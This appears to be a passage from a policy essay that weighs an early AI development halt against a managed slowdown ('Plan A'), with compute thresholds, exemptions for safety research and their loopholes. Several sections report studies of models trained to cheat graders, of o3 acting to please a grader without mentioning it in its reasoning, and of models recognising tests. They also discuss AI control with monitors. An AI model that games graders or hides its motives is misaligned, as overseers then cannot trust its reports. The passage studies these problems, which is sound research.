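| Experiment | Training compute | Status under the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One run on gpt-oss-120b | About 6 × 10^17 FLOP | Free |
| One run on a copy of o3 | Below 10^22 FLOP at any plausible size | Free, but probably in a monitored facility |
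| A new series of copies from a stronger model | Probably far above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

Testing the 144 altered models on code produced about 600,000 recorded attempts. This testing is inference, which the training limits don't cover. The monitored facility would be needed because adjusting all of a model's weights usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so 16 H100s could handle only about 80 billion weights.

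The agreement would let researchers study the existing copies of o3 for decades. It would stop them from making a similar series of copies with a more capable model, because nobody could do more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an old one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues argue that developers should look for reward-seeking during training as well as after release. Researchers would have much more to study during a halt if companies saved copies throughout their largest training runs before it began.

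### Whether findings carry over to stronger models

Researchers who had only the early copy of o3 would have found a modest effect. With about 300 attempts for each belief, they could have been fairly sure the effect was real, but they couldn't have predicted from the result how large it would become. If other faults grow in the same way, decades of work on capped models could miss the ones that matter most.

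Greater size doesn't always make a fault worse, though. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. They measured how far each model's choice between two coding styles shifted towards the grader's preference. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a much larger model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already judged that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly, so the difference may be due more to the training than to the size of the model.

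Methods for finding faults may carry over to other models better than measurements of those faults. Højmark and colleagues first trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. Their method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please in most cases, although the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The method then gave plausible results on o3. Sheshadri and colleagues report that techniques used to investigate the deliberately faulty model later helped audit production models.

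This evidence is encouraging but thin. Nobody knows o3's true loyalties, so nobody can confirm that the method measured them correctly.

Other methods have failed as models improved. The simplest test for this fault is to tell the model in the prompt what the grader wants and see whether it obeys. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead. Højmark and colleagues also note that training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. A team that worked only with models less aware of being tested or graded might have missed both problems.

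Under a 10^24 FLOP ceiling, researchers could train models of many sizes and plot how a fault changes with size. They would have to extrapolate the trend across a 500-fold increase in compute to reach the largest runs of late 2025. That might work for a fault that grows smoothly, but it would give no warning of one that appears suddenly.

One of Plan A's co-authors argues that if the world had paused to study safety before anyone invented the Transformer, researchers might have had to discard most of their results afterwards. This concern applies less to a halt that also restricts research, because developers could resume with much the same methods they had when they stopped. But they would eventually have to build larger models with those methods, and would then encounter any faults that appear only at that scale.

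The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting a halt's restrictions include "a years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems". During the halt, researchers could build that record only on old models and on new ones below the ceiling. The record would be good evidence about superintelligence only if solutions that work on these models also work on superintelligent ones.

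### The critical window

felipecalerof's case for a slowdown rests on the critical window, when AI is close enough to a dangerous level for safety work to be especially useful. A good slowdown, on this view, maximises useful work and not simply time:

value of a delay = years at each level of capability × usefulness of a year's work at that level, added up over all levels

Suppose a year of research is worth 1 unit with today's models and 4 units inside the window. A ten-year halt today is then worth 10 units, and a four-year slowdown inside the window is worth 16. If a year of research inside the window were worth only 1.5 units, the slowdown would be worth 6, and the halt would be better.

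felipecalerof accepts that a full pause may be right if work becomes only slightly more useful as AI approaches the dangerous level. That would be so if findings from weaker models carried over well and AI added little to the research. The choice between an early halt and a later slowdown therefore depends partly on experiments like the ones with o3.

The window may differ from one danger to another, and people may not know when they are in it. Safety research at a fixed capability level also becomes less productive as researchers solve the easier problems, so governments might have to let capabilities rise a little and then slow them again. Staying in the window longer also gives thieves more time to steal the weights and more people time to misuse the models.

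### Stopping early

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, sets out the case for halting AI development early. The halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that development could resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. The team lists "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt, since researchers would still have to work out how to develop AI safely. They would rely mainly on theory, the study of existing models and human effort. Some supporters of a halt also hope that biotechnology will make people more intelligent, so that a later generation of researchers can solve problems that current researchers can't.

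A halt could still allow AI to do safety research. Today's models can already do some of this work. Anthropic's models, for example, outperformed two human researchers on an open-ended safety problem. But the same models can also do capabilities research, so an agreement that restricted their use for capabilities research might also restrict their use for safety research.

### Using stronger AI under control

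Plan A would let AI become more capable and use it for safety research. One co-author thinks that solving alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. Completing 300 years' worth in a ten-year slowdown would require research to move 30 times as fast as it does now.

Human researchers alone would struggle to match that. If governments paid for ten times as many researchers and progress rose in proportion, a 30-year halt would also produce 300 years' worth of work. If progress rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, the halt would produce about 95 years' worth. The same rule would apply to AI researchers, so a 30-fold speed-up would take 900 times as much labour. Companies could supply that labour by running more copies of a model, but they could never hire that many people.

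The AI systems doing the research might have goals of their own, so the plan relies on AI control, which means getting useful work from a model without trusting it. Developers limit what the model can access, use other models to monitor it, and have people examine suspicious work. Control works best where people can check an answer more easily than they can find it. It helps much less if a model proposes a plausible theory of alignment that no one can verify.

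### Paying safety taxes

A slowdown would also let developers accept larger safety taxes, the efficiency lost by using a safer method. The usual example is keeping a model's reasoning readable. Developers could ban neuralese, which is reasoning in a form humans can't read, and use extra computing power to make up for any lost efficiency.

Companies in a race can adopt safety methods only if the methods need little extra compute. If effective compute grows 12× a year, a two-month lead is a 1.5× advantage and a nine-month lead is a 6.4× advantage. A company with a two-month lead would fall behind if it used a method that needed twice as much compute. Under a verified agreement, every company would use the extra compute, so none would lose its place. Training runs under Plan A would grow about 4.6× a year, and at that rate a method that needed ten times as much compute would use up about 18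 months of growth.

However, the tax creates its own overhang, because a country that broke the agreement could drop the safe method and immediately gain the tenfold advantage.

A model's readable reasoning can also leave out what influences its actions. In tests designed to expose reward-seeking, the early and late copies of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of attempts, then, a model acted to please the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's study of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of sampled episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned. Keeping reasoning readable would be worth the sacrifice if it gave developers a good chance of catching trouble, but they would still need to look inside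 the model.

### How much the management of a slowdown matters

The same Plan A co-author has published personal estimates of the chance of a great future in three cases.

| Case | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A well | 95% |
| A ten-year slowdown through strict compute caps, with no exemption for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

On these figures, a crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points and good management adds another 45. A five-year slowdown with large safety taxes and good use of AI researchers might therefore reduce the risk more than ten years of crude caps. The co-author warns that a badly run pause could do harm by using up political support.

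These numbers are judgments, and the 95% applies only if the plan succeeds. Another Plan A author estimates a 50% chance that the agreement would break down. If that is right, and a breakdown left the world no better off than if there had been no slowdown, the 95% would fall to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 58%. The same adjustment would reduce the figure for crude caps to 35%. Both adjusted figures are somewhat too low, because a few years of good research would still have some value after a breakdown.

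The 50% figure isn't an estimate for the MIRI agreement, which allows exemptions and might last for decades. Still, a defender of Plan A has said that a major weakness of MIRI's treaty is that it would substantially slow practical safety research that depends on new models.

Supporters of a halt reply that the 95% figure is based on the assumption that the hardest part will go well. Scher and colleagues think the first AI systems able to do general research may not be capable enough to solve alignment quickly. More capable systems might be, but building them would increase the danger the research is meant to remove. Developers would also need good reason to believe that the AI systems doing the research were either trustworthy or safely under control, and Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely. They concede that the plan might work if companies became far more cautious, but call relying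 on it an irresponsible gamble.

Another objection is that governments could not hold AI inside the window for long. A commenter on thezvi's introduction to Plan A doubts that millions of AIs at the level of top human experts could work for years without producing superintelligence, and would expect it within a few years, long before 2040. Plan A has a ceiling to prevent this, but the objection is fair because the AIs that study safety would understand how to build their successors.

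Halt supporters also argue that the later benefits would still be available after an early stop. The body that runs the treaty could approve stronger models once researchers had made a convincing case for their safety, and development could then proceed as gradually as Plan A intends. Plan A's supporters answer that the treaty may not survive that long. Their fallback is a more stable halt, which governments might agree to if stronger models provided clear evidence that alignment is too hard.

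The halt's supporters are right that work by untrusted AI is weak evidence on questions whose answers people can't check. But research limited to today's models has a similar weakness, because people can't check whether its findings apply to stronger ones. Plan A would at least reveal faults that appear between today's capability level and the plan's ceiling. Whether that is worth the danger depends on how reliably developers can control the models with those faults.

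### Exemptions and loopholes

Any cap that exempts safety research needs a way to identify it, which is difficult because much alignment work also makes AI more useful. Developers adopted training on human feedback partly to make language models follow people's intentions, and it helped turn those models into successful products. A better way to catch cheating during reinforcement learning would make models more honest, but also more capable, because they would have to solve the problems properly.

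Even a modest exemption could therefore become a large loophole. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s is allowed to use 5% of them for safety research without limits. Those 5,000 chips could run 625 experiments at once with eight chips each, and about half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight. The company could exploit the exemption without lying, by favouring safety projects that were likely to improve its products.

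Governments could require approval for each large project, as the MIRI agreement does. Officials could reject work that would obviously improve AI capabilities and set conditions on the rest. But researchers often change an experiment after seeing the first results. Under the agreement, the technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance. That arrangement suits a planned training run better than an open-ended investigation. Either government might also refuse a project because it feared the other would benefit more.

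Governments could allow one large training run at a shared, jointly monitored site, save copies of the model throughout training, and let researchers from many countries study them there. If each study used 10^20 FLOP, a thousand studies would add 0.1% to the compute used by a 10^26 FLOP run. This would suit work like the o3 study, in which making the copies takes most of the compute. A single exemption, which inspectors could watch closely, would also replace many separate ones.

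However, the site would hold the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent, and researchers would remember what they learned there. The MIRI agreement would require an explicit exemption for such a run, whereas Plan A's research sites would routinely work in much this way.

Public logs would let outsiders look for capabilities work labelled as safety research. Outsiders could also run experiments at Plan A's research sites, so a study like the one on o3 would no longer require a partnership with the developer. But logs would reveal a useful method too late to stop it from spreading. Later models might also be trained on published tests, which would make them better at recognising those tests.

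Publication would also weaken companies' incentive to do safety research, since competitors could use the results without paying for them. The Plan A co-author proposes large public subsidies. Another proposal is to give a company a temporary patent on a safety method it develops, which would let it release a more capable model than its competitors for a while. This would reward useful work but also give companies a reason to exaggerate how much safer their methods were.

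Each of these arrangements suits a different size of experiment. Small studies of existing models need no exemption, and requiring one would mostly waste researchers' time. Approval is reasonable for medium-sized runs, where a delay of a few weeks does little harm. For the largest runs, a shared site with public records looks safer than separate exemptions for each company, because other researchers could see both the safety results and any gain in capability. Both governments would also learn the same things at the same time. In Gan's model, a pause stays worthwhile for longer when the two sides match and verify each other's safety research.
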